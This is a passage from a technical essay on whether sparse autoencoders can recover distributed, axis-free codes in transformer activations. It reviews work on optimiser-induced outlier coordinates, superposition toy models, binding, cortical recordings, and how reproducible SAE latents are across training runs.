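This falls roughly in proportion to $1/m$, much more slowly than an exponential. For 10 of 100 coordinates, the bound is 126 percent, which excludes nothing, and the true share is the 44 percent calculated earlier. For 10 of 1,000, the bound is 17 percent and the true share is about 8 percent. An SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents would therefore also lose most of a very high-dimensional cloud, but a cloud of 100 dimensions could still leave a substantial trace in its latents. Even under an $\ell_1$ penalty, the result requires $\lambda$ to stay fixed as $m$ grows. If $\lambda$ shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, $u$ and the recovered share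 would not change. But a real SAE applies one penalty to the whole activation, so lowering it for one subspace would also admit more small latents elsewhere.

The fixed dictionary is a more serious limitation. Ma and colleagues call it a best case because its atoms span the right subspace, which would allow perfect reconstruction without the penalty. With the penalty, an overcomplete dictionary can do much better because it has atoms that point much closer to each activation. In 100 dimensions, a typical coordinate along a fixed axis is $0.1b$, well below the threshold of $0.25b$. The best of 16,384 well-spread atoms has a cosine of about 0.42 with the activation, so its inner product is about $0.42b$, well above the threshold.

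We can estimate how much difference this makes. At the minimum of the penalised loss, the inner product of the remaining error with any atom is at most $\lambda/2$, because otherwise making that atom more active would lower the loss. Suppose the atoms are spread so evenly that every direction has a cosine of at least 0.42 with some atom or its negative. The remaining error then has length at most $0.25b/0.42$, or about $0.6b$, so at most about 35 percent of the variance is unexplained. With the same penalty and the same cloud, the orthonormal dictionary leaves 98 percent unexplained. This estimate assumes an ideal arrangement of atoms and an ideal encoder, and actual SAEs have neither. But it shows that the theorem does not prove SAEs must discard a high-dimensional Gaussian part. They may instead cover it with arbitrary atoms, if training devotes enough of the dictionary to it.

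Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they analyse an idealised objective, not the training of an SAE. A typical SAE learns its atoms and computes its code with a single linear map and a nonlinearity, so the code may not minimise the penalised loss. Its latents are also usually non-negative, whereas the codes in the theorem can have either sign. With non-negative codes, perpendicular atoms would capture only the positive half of each Gaussian coordinate, and capturing the negative half would take a second atom pointing the opposite way.

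The Gaussian assumption matters as much as the number of dimensions. Suppose 100 features lie along perpendicular directions, and exactly one is active on each input, at strength $b$ or $-b$ with equal probability. They occupy 100 dimensions, and their variances and correlations are identical to those of the Gaussian part. But the penalty has the same effect on each of them as on the cue. The active coordinate keeps three quarters of its strength, and the code explains 94 percent of the variance, whether there are 100 such features or 10,000. In the theorem, the loss comes from spreading the energy of every activation over many small coordinates. Finding that the information an SAE misses occupies many dimensions is therefore not enough to show that it forms a round cloud, because sparse features that the SAE never learned could occupy just as many.

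## Why a network might learn a distributed code, and why it might not

Activations spread equally in all directions are easy to calculate with, but a trained network will have them only if training favours this arrangement or at least doesn't discourage it. Layers that treat all directions alike allow such a code, as does information that the network needs on every token. Sparse data make it less likely, as do later layers that have to pick out single features.

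### What singles out an axis

As with word embeddings, we can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the outputs, because every component reads from it and writes to it through a matrix that can absorb the rotation. This symmetry allows a code without preferred axes but does not cause the network to learn one, since it is equally compatible with a sparse code whose atoms point in random directions.

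The hidden layer of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the main component of a transformer besides attention, does have a privileged basis because of its activation function. When Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer of their toy models, the features lined up with the neurons. Many neurons each represented a single feature, and as the features became sparser, more neurons represented several.

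Contrary to this reasoning, some coordinates of the residual stream stand out from the rest. Tim Dettmers had reported that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. They measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a distribution with heavy tails. The kurtosis of the coordinates of a single activation was far above 3, whereas it would be about 3 if every feature pointed in a random direction. Randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3.

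One possible cause of the heavy tails was normalisation, which rescales each activation and usually also multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor. A version that treats all directions alike left the tails as heavy as before. Another possible cause was rounding error, which might make it useful to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model at random changed its test loss by less than a new random seed does. The researchers then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The heavy tails reappeared in the axes in which the layers store their weights when all layers shared one rotation, but only small tails remained when each layer had its own.

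This left the optimiser, Adam, as the most likely cause, although the experiments did not prove its role. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients. Without the averaging, the step reduces to the sign of each gradient entry. A gradient of (5, 0) then gives the step (1, 0). In rotated axes, the same gradient might be (3, 4), which gives the step (1, 1), about 8 degrees away from the gradient. Plain gradient descent follows the gradient in both cases.

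Later work largely confirmed the suspicion. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with different optimisers. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight separately) and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. But the model trained with stochastic gradient descent was also the worst at predicting text, so the outliers could have been a result of better training. To test this, they ran Adam in randomly rotated axes. Together with a change to the attention function, this lowered the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found lower kurtosis with rotated versions of Adam and of the related optimiser AdaFactor.

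Adam does get some benefit from the original axes, however. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that rotating the space of all a transformer's weights makes Adam train it worse, and that rotating only within each layer does less harm. This probably does not contradict the 2023 result, where rotating the residual stream did not harm the models, because that rotation leaves the neurons inside each layer unchanged.

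Other optimisers do not have this dependence. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that the updates of Muon and Shampoo, like those of gradient descent, rotate along with the weights. Singh also trained pairs of transformers that differed at the start only by a rotation inside each attention head, which does not affect the output. The two copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of training their attention weights differed by 56 percent. The experiment did not examine the residual stream. A variant of Muon has already been used to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). Outliers may not be weaker in such models, because the embeddings, which write directly into the residual stream, are usually still trained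 with Adam.

We can infer little about the remaining dimensions from a few special coordinates. Kaul and colleagues model an activation as one outlier coordinate plus a round Gaussian that carries the information, although they assume the Gaussian rather than measure it. The network's task may also favour directions unrelated to the coordinates. In a 2026 post, Guda argued that the residual stream is organised around the output direction of the token the model is about to predict. Across the models he tested, this direction was 84 to 87 degrees from the main axes of variance. These angles suggest a slight alignment, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions would typically be about 89 degrees from any given axis. Guda instead stresses how close to perpendicular they are. The result comes from a single author.

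### Dense features get dimensions of their own

A stronger reason to expect a distributed code comes from how often the network needs a piece of information. The toy models of Elhage and colleagues compress $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then try to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each feature is nonzero with probability $p$, and its value is then drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and $p = 1$, the model kept the five most important features along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When features were rarer, it also stored some of the others, first as antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one line.

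We can work out the smallest case by hand, with two equally important features and one dimension. If the model stores only the first feature and always outputs the mean of the second, the expected loss is the variance of the second, $p/3 - p^2/4$. An antipodal pair makes an error only when both features are active, and its expected loss is $p^2/3$. The pair has the lower loss when $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.05$ its loss is 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for the single feature, but at $p = 1$ its loss is 0.33, compared with 0.083.

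In the dense case, the model can also store the average of the two features. At $p = 1$ this gives the same loss of 0.083, so the model gains nothing by keeping the features apart. Without the bias $b$, storing the average is better. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, credit Tom McGrath with an exact calculation that gives this solution for important features of low sparsity.

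Shi and colleagues also describe a result by Scherlis and colleagues for a related toy model with a quadratic loss. Features can share dimensions in the best solution only if their kurtosis exceeds 3, the value for a Gaussian. A feature that is 1 or −1 with total probability $p$, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, so it can share dimensions only if it is active less than a third of the time. A feature spread uniformly over an interval has a kurtosis of 1.8, so it gets either a whole dimension or none.

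A language model probably needs some information at every token, such as the position in the text, the language or the tone. If this information consists of a hundred numbers with similar variances, the toy models suggest that it would fill a hundred dimensions in an arbitrary orientation. The model would tend to represent rarer features outside those dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of five features sharing a plane more frequent, the other four moved away from it.

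This is the best argument for expecting a trained network's activations to form a round cloud, but the toy models do not quite produce one. Their dense features are uniform, so ICA could in principle still identify the axes if the model stored each feature separately. Such a code would have a meaningful basis but not a sparse one. The axes become unidentifiable only if the features are Gaussian or each stored dimension mixes many of them.

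Some evidence from trained networks fits the prediction that networks don't store dense information in superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features from how evenly an SAE spreads its activity over its latents. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, they found no more features than neurons, even after compressing the networks, and they suggest that the inputs were not sparse enough. In toy models, their measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. But it depends on the SAE finding real features, and an SAE can also cover a cloud of activations with arbitrary directions.

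### Binding

A network may also need a distributed code to record which properties belong together. Simply adding the patterns for each property cannot do this, as with the semi-local code for colours and shapes. *Tensor Product Variable Binding* (Smolensky, 1990) proposed binding two patterns by multiplying every entry of the first by every entry of the second, then representing a scene as the sum of its bound pairs.

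Let red be (1, 1) and blue (1, −1) on two colour units, and let circle be (1, 1) and square (1, −1) on two shape units. A red circle with a blue square is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

We find the colour of the circle by multiplying this matrix by the circle pattern (1, 1), which gives (2, 2), or red at twice its strength. Multiplying by the square pattern gives (2, −2), or blue at twice its strength. The matrix for a red square and a blue circle would have −2 in its lower right corner, so the code distinguishes the two scenes.

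The patterns for a red circle and a red square are perpendicular in this code, so no single "red" atom can account for both. The network computes the pattern for each pair of colour and shape from its parts, rather than giving the pair its own atom, and can bind a colour and a shape that it has never seen together. A dictionary could include an atom for every pair, but 10,000 objects in 100 possible roles would take a million atoms, most of them rarely active.

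Tensor products also grow quickly, because binding two vectors of length $d$ takes $d^2$ numbers. Plate (1995), in *Holographic Reduced Representations*, kept the length at $d$ with circular convolution:

$$c_k = \sum_{j=0}^{d-1} a_j\, b_{(k-j) \bmod d}$$

Each entry of $c$ is the sum of $d$ entries of the tensor product, so recovering a part gives only a noisy copy, which one then matches to the nearest known pattern. With the two-unit patterns above, the red circle becomes (2, 2), but the red square becomes (0, 0) and is lost. Plate used long random vectors, which make such losses very unlikely. With these vectors, a bound pair is nearly perpendicular to both of its parts, and the sum of many pairs looks like Gaussian noise.

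It is unclear whether transformers bind in either way. Wattenberg and Viégas use a simpler scheme in their toxicity example, with a fixed matrix for each role, and note that attention layers do something similar but not identical. For $m$ features and two roles, an SAE should then find $2m$ atoms, two "echoes" of each feature. Binding with a fixed role in a tensor product is also linear, so the same argument applies. If each input contains only a few pairs, the code is still sparse and its atoms are still meaningful, but there are very many of them. Binding is therefore mainly a reason to expect missing atoms. It leads to a code without axes only if the bound patterns already lacked axes.

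### Evidence from the cortex

Neuroscientists have measured distributed codes in animals. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed 237 neurons from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. With four possible objects and two kinds of memory test, there were 24 conditions. If each neuron added separate effects of the test, the first object and the second object, the average responses could span at most 8 dimensions. They spanned nearly all 24, because many neurons responded to particular combinations of test and objects, a property called nonlinear mixed selectivity. When the monkeys made errors, the number of dimensions fell.

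More dimensions let a linear readout separate the conditions in more ways. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found the same advantage in mice, in recordings of more than 14,000 neurons from 43 cortical regions. Nearly all groupings of the conditions were linearly separable, and neurons within a region rarely fell into distinct functional types. But mixing is not complete. *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) found that a decoder trained on some conditions often worked on others, as it would if the brain kept the task variables partly separate.

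These results do not distinguish a sparse code from a code without axes. A local code with one neuron for each of the 24 conditions would also have 24 dimensions, and after a rotation every neuron would respond to many conditions.

The same problem affects a well-known result on vision. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, recorded about 10,000 neurons in mice that saw 2,800 natural images. The variance along the $n$-th principal component fell roughly as $1/n$, with an exponent of about 1.04. They showed that if the variance fell much more slowly, the code could not be smooth, and tiny changes to an image could change the response a great deal. With that exponent, the first 10 of 2,800 components hold about 38 percent of the variance. They would hold 0.4 percent if the variance were spread equally across all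 the components. Pospisil and Pillow (2024), in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, reanalysed such data with a new estimator and found that the variance of the later components falls faster still. We can't tell from either spectrum whether the code is sparse, because sparse features could produce both.

Much of the biological reasoning also does not apply to artificial networks. Neurons are noisy, so a brain benefits from spreading information over many of them, whereas a trained network usually computes without noise. Each spike uses energy, but a large value in a residual stream uses no more than a small one. Coordinates of the residual stream are also not physical units with their own thresholds, as neurons are. The mathematics of linear readouts and the link between the spectrum and smoothness do apply to artificial networks.

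### Pressures toward sparse codes

Most features of text are absent most of the time. For example, few sentences are about chemistry or contain a French word. In the toy models, a network can store such features in superposition, using far fewer dimensions than if each feature had its own, but a later layer must still be able to extract them.

A network's neurons start by computing inner products, so they face the same cross-talk as an SAE's encoder. In 2,304 dimensions, with 50 features active at equal strength along random directions, the typical error in reading one of them is about 15 percent of its strength. With 500 active features, it is 47 percent. The requirement is stricter when a single linear map must read every feature accurately on every permitted input. Shi and colleagues report that the number of dimensions needed then grows almost with the square of the number of active features.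 Compressed sensing needs only roughly proportional growth, but it requires a search for the sparsest explanation, which one layer of a network cannot run. The result from Shi and colleagues covers only linear readouts, so a ReLU may reduce the error.

Computing new features also requires sparse inputs. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that must detect every pair of active features among $m$ yes-or-no features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In the paper's construction, each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and subtracts 1, so after the ReLU it is active only if at least two of its features are present. The average of the neurons that read both features of a pair then indicates whether both are active.

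If 5 of the 1,000 features are active and each neuron reads 50 features, a neuron reads 0.25 active features on average, and false alarms are rare. If 300 are active, it reads about 15, so almost every neuron is on and the average carries little information about any one pair. For sparse inputs, the number of neurons needed grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are in superposition. But these factors are large. In the proof for inputs that are not in superposition, $\log^8 m$ alone exceeds five million for 1,000 features, so the saving appears only in much larger networks.

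Computation also limits how much superposition a network can use. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) recounts Adler and Shavit's proof that, for many tasks, a network needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ neurons to compute $m'$ outputs. On such tasks, the number of outputs a layer can compute is at most roughly the square of its number of neurons, whereas it can store exponentially many features if few are active at once. Borobia and colleagues note that Adler and Shavit's construction comes close to this limit by applying a threshold after each stage, which resets every feature to either yes or no.

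Clean values matter because a property that a probe can read may still be unusable for the next layer. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features that a plane merely separates from features that a readout recovers as nearly 0 or nearly 1. An MLP can easily compute whether two features are both present if a readout recovers each one this cleanly. If the features are merely separable, there may be no MLP that makes the combination linearly readable, because the gap between yes and no can be arbitrarily small. A round cloud has no gap along any direction. Training therefore favors separating a yes-or-no property's two groups of activations if later layers combine that property with others, and this separation makes the distribution along the property's readout direction non-Gaussian.

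This pressure need not apply to a property with many values. An attention head can compare the positions of two tokens by taking an inner product between their activations, and rotating the axes does not change the result. A network could use a whole subspace this way without needing any single direction in it to be clean.

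## How sparse autoencoders behave when many dictionaries fit equally well

If a network uses all directions in a subspace equally, an SAE trained on the activations still has to describe that subspace with particular atoms. The data don't determine which ones, so the choice depends on the random initial weights, and a second SAE should learn different atoms. SAEs do vary a lot between training runs, but they also vary when the activations have definite features, and even when nearly all the variance lies along a single line.

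### Same span, different atoms

The simplest case is an autoencoder without any sparsity. Suppose its atoms are perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $W$, so that the code is $z = W^\top x$ and the reconstruction is $WW^\top x$. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) includes a short proof that replacing $W$ with $WQ$, where $Q$ is any rotation, leaves every reconstruction unchanged:

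$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = W QQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The latents, however, change from $z$ to $Q^\top z$. A linear probe that uses all the latents works equally well after the rotation, because its weights can undo it, but a probe that uses only one latent may get worse. For example, if a property matches the first of two uncorrelated latents with equal variance, each new latent has a correlation of only 0.71 with that property after a 45-degree rotation.

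Sparsity normally removes this freedom, since most rotations of a sparse code are no longer sparse. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives conditions under which the only remaining freedom is the order of the latents. In a round cloud, sparsity does not help. If we rotate an SAE's encoder and decoder together by a rotation $R$ of the subspace, and leave out the biases for simplicity, the expected error becomes

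$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R\,W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}R^\top x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert R^\top x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}R^\top x)\rVert^2$$

Because $R^\top x$ has the same distribution as $x$, this equals the error of the original SAE. The latents also keep the same distribution, so a sparsity penalty does not change either. Every solution therefore belongs to a family of equally good solutions, one for each rotation.

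The strong claim predicts that the atoms will change from run to run but their span will stay the same. An SAE whose atoms missed one dimension of the subspace would lose all the variance in that dimension, so every run should cover the whole subspace if enough latents are active.

### Measuring agreement between runs

The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so comparing two SAEs requires first pairing their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the latents once by their atoms and once by their encoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. This threshold is strict because random directions in thousands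 of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same MLP of Llama 3 8B with the same data, shared only 30 percent of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,000 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent. The cosine similarities between latents fell into two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones.

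A round cloud would produce this result, but so would a long list of rare features if each run learned a different selection from it. Such a list would explain why the overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries, which have room for more rare features. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M to see whether the unmatched latents would eventually turn up in other runs. About 35 percent of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly with each added run, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that reaches zero. If the list of missing features were short, the unmatched share should have approached zero, but nine runs cannot rule out a very long list.

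Unmatched latents often had good explanations. One responded to definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91 on a test of predicting where the latent is active. The latent paired with it in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.27, responded to punctuation and short connecting words. As with the arbitrary atoms discussed earlier, a convincing label does not show that another run would find the same direction.

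In small subspaces, atoms can also have high cosine similarity by chance. Suppose two SAEs each spread 16,384 atoms at random over the same subspace. In 20 dimensions, the chance that an atom from the first has a cosine above 0.7 with at least one atom from the second is more than 90 percent. In 30 dimensions the chance is about 10 percent, and in 100 dimensions the best match typically has a cosine of only 0.38. High agreement is therefore evidence that the atoms are not arbitrary only if the subspace has enough dimensions for the number of atoms in it.

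Two SAEs can also have the same atoms and still encode an activation differently. With the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the activation (2, 1) is twice the first atom plus the second, but it is also the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both codes have two active latents and no reconstruction error. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. They therefore measure how closely SAEs agree on codes as well as on atoms.

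A low score on either measure does not show that the competing dictionaries are equally good. *PhysSAE* (2026) interprets an average matched cosine of about 0.35, in SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations, as a sign of different but equally valid decompositions, but poor training could produce the same number.

### Which latents come back

In a larger experiment, described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active on each token. The runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. For each latent of one SAE, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own atom. They called a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs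 had a match, and unstable if at most 5 percent did. About 52 percent of the latents were stable and 10 percent were unstable.

The unstable share fell with longer training at first but levelled off at about 8 percent after ten billion tokens, so too little training cannot fully explain the instability. Stability also depends on what the network has learned. For a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, although many latents' explanations still scored highly.

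To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero. They compared $N$ stable latents with $4N$ unstable ones because unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18 percent of tokens, while stable ones are active on 0.44 percent. Removing the unstable latents barely reduced the explained variance and only slightly worsened the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the activation. Removing a quarter as many stable latents did considerably more damage.

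These frequencies allow a rough check on whether the unstable latents cover a round cloud. About 1,600 latents, each active on 0.18 percent of tokens, make up on average about three of the 64 latents active on each token. By the formula for an ideal dictionary, three active atoms out of 1,600 could explain 90 percent of a round cloud only if it had fewer than 20 dimensions. In 450 dimensions, they could explain about 9 percent.

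Yet the unstable atoms do spread over hundreds of dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this with the effective rank, which is computed from the singular values of the matrix of atoms:

$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{s_k}{\sum_j s_j}$$

The effective rank is $r$ if $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero. For unstable atoms, it was about 450 to 500, or 59 to 65 percent of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 percent for equally large sets of stable atoms. The subspace of the unstable atoms is therefore low-dimensional only relative to that of the stable atoms. If it holds a round cloud, the unstable latents capture very little of the cloud, and most of the cloud must lie in the reconstruction error or in latents that are neither stable nor unstable.

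The span of the unstable atoms reappeared across runs, as the strong claim predicts. The main singular directions of one run's unstable atoms accounted for the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as for its own. A classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one SAE worked nearly as well on another. But two random subspaces that each have 60 percent of the space's dimensions overlap a great deal. Atoms also tend to point in directions where the activations have high variance, and those directions are the same in every run. We should therefore expect some agreement even if the unstable atoms did not come from one particular block of the activation.

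The word "substring" occurred in 39 percent of the explanations of unstable latents and 11 percent of those of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4 percent of the explanations of unstable latents and 32 percent of those of stable ones. According to their explanations, typical unstable latents responded to words starting with "Tor" or "Div". These latents could be rare features, with each run learning a different selection. They could also be parts of a shared representation of spelling, which has many degrees of freedom and is relevant to almost every token. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

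A synthetic model shows that SAEs can learn unstable latents even when the true features are definite. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a plane, and built each activation by adding 8 of them. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs must have learned fewer than 20 atoms for the plane or mixed them with directions outside it. If each run had only chosen a different 20 random directions within the plane, they would have been so crowded that nearly every one would have had a match in another run.

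The researchers recovered some of the hidden features in this model. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's own atoms were. In a round cloud, the same procedure should produce only the clusters that the selection itself creates. Because the method requires knowing the number of hidden features, the researchers present it only as a diagnostic for the synthetic model.

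### One axis and many dictionaries

Even a single high-variance axis can make SAE atoms unstable. The residual streams of many language models contain massive activations, which are very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions (related to the outlier coordinates discussed earlier). Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along the first principal component. They trained SAEs with 64 active latents several times on each model and ranked the latents by how much zeroing each one raised the model's loss. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

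A small calculation shows how this happens. Let $v$ be the dominant direction and $u$ any direction perpendicular to it, and take the atoms

$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

The two atoms sum to exactly $v$, so an SAE can reconstruct an activation $a v$ by setting both latents to $a$. A second run may use another perpendicular direction $u'$ in place of $u$. Its atoms then have a cosine of only 0.25 with those of the first run, but the reconstruction is just as accurate. Keeping only the 64 largest latents does not favour a single atom along $v$ over such a pair, as long as the SAE has spare latents.

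The same calculation explains why these latents appear so important. If we remove $d_+$, the remaining $a\,d_-$ contains a large component along $u$ that nothing cancels. Delisle and Tan tested this by removing only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this alone reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average rise in loss. Setting a latent to zero therefore measured damage to the SAE's own cancellation more than the latent's role in the network.

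An $\ell_1$ penalty does distinguish the two solutions. A single atom along $v$ needs one latent of size $a$, whereas the pair needs two of that size, so the penalty for the pair is twice as high. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to their GPT-2 SAEs, sharing among the top 50 latents rose from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The number of active latents (64.0 before, 63.5 after) and the reconstruction accuracy hardly changed. The instability of these latents therefore came from the training objective, not from a lack of preferred axes in the activations.

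The calculation with two atoms explains why the penalty matters, but the penalty did more than replace pairs with a single atom. The number of atoms partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and these made up 73 percent of the new top 50. Of these, 72 percent now recurred, compared with 3 percent before. The average cosine between the matched atoms' components outside the dominant direction also rose, from 0.17 to 0.83.

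Delisle and Tan correct for this by subtracting the dominant component from each activation, training the SAE on the rest, and then adding the component back. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than others, this raised sharing among the top 50 latents from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Researchers with an existing SAE can get a similar result by excluding from the ranking any atoms partly aligned with the dominant direction. Sharing across whole dictionaries remained at 44–68 percent, so the dominant direction accounts for the most conspicuous unstable latents but not for the majority of unstable latents.

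A stronger penalty also reduced some of this remaining instability. In a comparison of two runs on Pythia 1.4B, it raised sharing across the dictionary from 62.5 to 79.4 percent, while the unexplained share of the variance outside the dominant direction rose only from 22.8 to 23.4 percent. A round cloud can't account for this, because no penalty on the latents can make two runs find the same axes in it. So at least part of the ordinary instability in that model was not due to missing axes. An even stronger penalty raised sharing to 92.8 percent, but it left only about 8 latents active and more than half of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

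Agreement can thus also rise because the SAE stops representing whatever is hard to identify. The GPT-2 results from Gerasimov and colleagues show a similar trade-off. SAEs trained with a ReLU and an $\ell_1$ penalty had almost no unstable latents (0.3 percent), but they explained 83 percent of the variance, against 89 percent for the main design at similar sparsity. Since an $\ell_1$ penalty suppresses variance spread over many dimensions, we would expect stable atoms and a larger error if a round cloud were present.

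The dominant direction also distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Delisle and Tan's SAEs reconstructed the dominant component almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. In Qwen 2.5 7B, where $w_1$ was about 99.9 percent, an SAE explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction. Their correction reduced this error by about a third. Across the models they tested, ordinary SAEs missed 12 to 33 percent of this remaining variance, so a high overall score does not rule out a distributed code.

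Delisle and Tan found that in models with massive activations, the most important latents were among the least reproducible, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents matter most. The two results are compatible because Delisle and Tan found the reversal only at the very top of the importance ranking. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation. A dominant direction also seems to have played little part in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues, where an SAE explained as little as 89 percent of the variance. If 97 percent of the variance had lain along one easily reconstructed line, as Delisle and Tan measured for GPT-2, the SAE would probably have explained more than that.

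### Dense latents

Latents that are active on a large share of tokens are perhaps the best place to look for a code without preferred axes, because information the network needs at every token should produce them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense latents, defined as those active on more than a tenth of tokens, in Gemma 2 2B, mostly with published SAEs.

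Most of the densest latents came in antipodal pairs, in which the two atoms pointed in nearly opposite directions, as did the two encoder vectors. We would expect such pairs from an SAE whose latents cannot be negative. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports the same pairing and links it to the main directions of variance in the residual stream.

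Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents are an artefact of training. At layer 25, they removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the span of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had dense latents again. This is good evidence that the activations contain a dense subspace. It doesn't show whether the axes within that subspace mean anything, because removing a subspace has the same effect whichever axes we use to describe it.

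The case for meaningful axes rests on the functions that the researchers assigned to individual latents:

| Class | What the latents track | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation above 0.4 with that distance |
| Context-binding | The current topic of the passage | Pushing activations along the atom steers the text towards that topic |
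| Null space | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of these directions changes how spread out the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share that letter |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Part of speech predicts activity fairly well in early layers |
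| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | One pair has a cosine above 0.75 with it |

The null-space latents provide the strongest evidence. More than a fifth of the length of their encoder vectors lies in the ten directions that, given the model's weights, have the least influence when an activation is turned into predictions. For 99.6 percent of all latents, the share is smaller. Among the latents most aligned with these directions, one had a much larger effect than the others on the entropy, or spread, of the predictions. The effect shrank when the researchers held the scaling factor of the final normalisation constant, which suggests that the model adjusts its confidence through that factor. The network itself therefore appears to give this axis a special role, even though the axis is always active.

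The position latents are less conclusive. If a dense subspace contains position along with other information, many directions in it will correlate with position to some degree, so a correlation of 0.4 doesn't show that the latent's direction is the best one.

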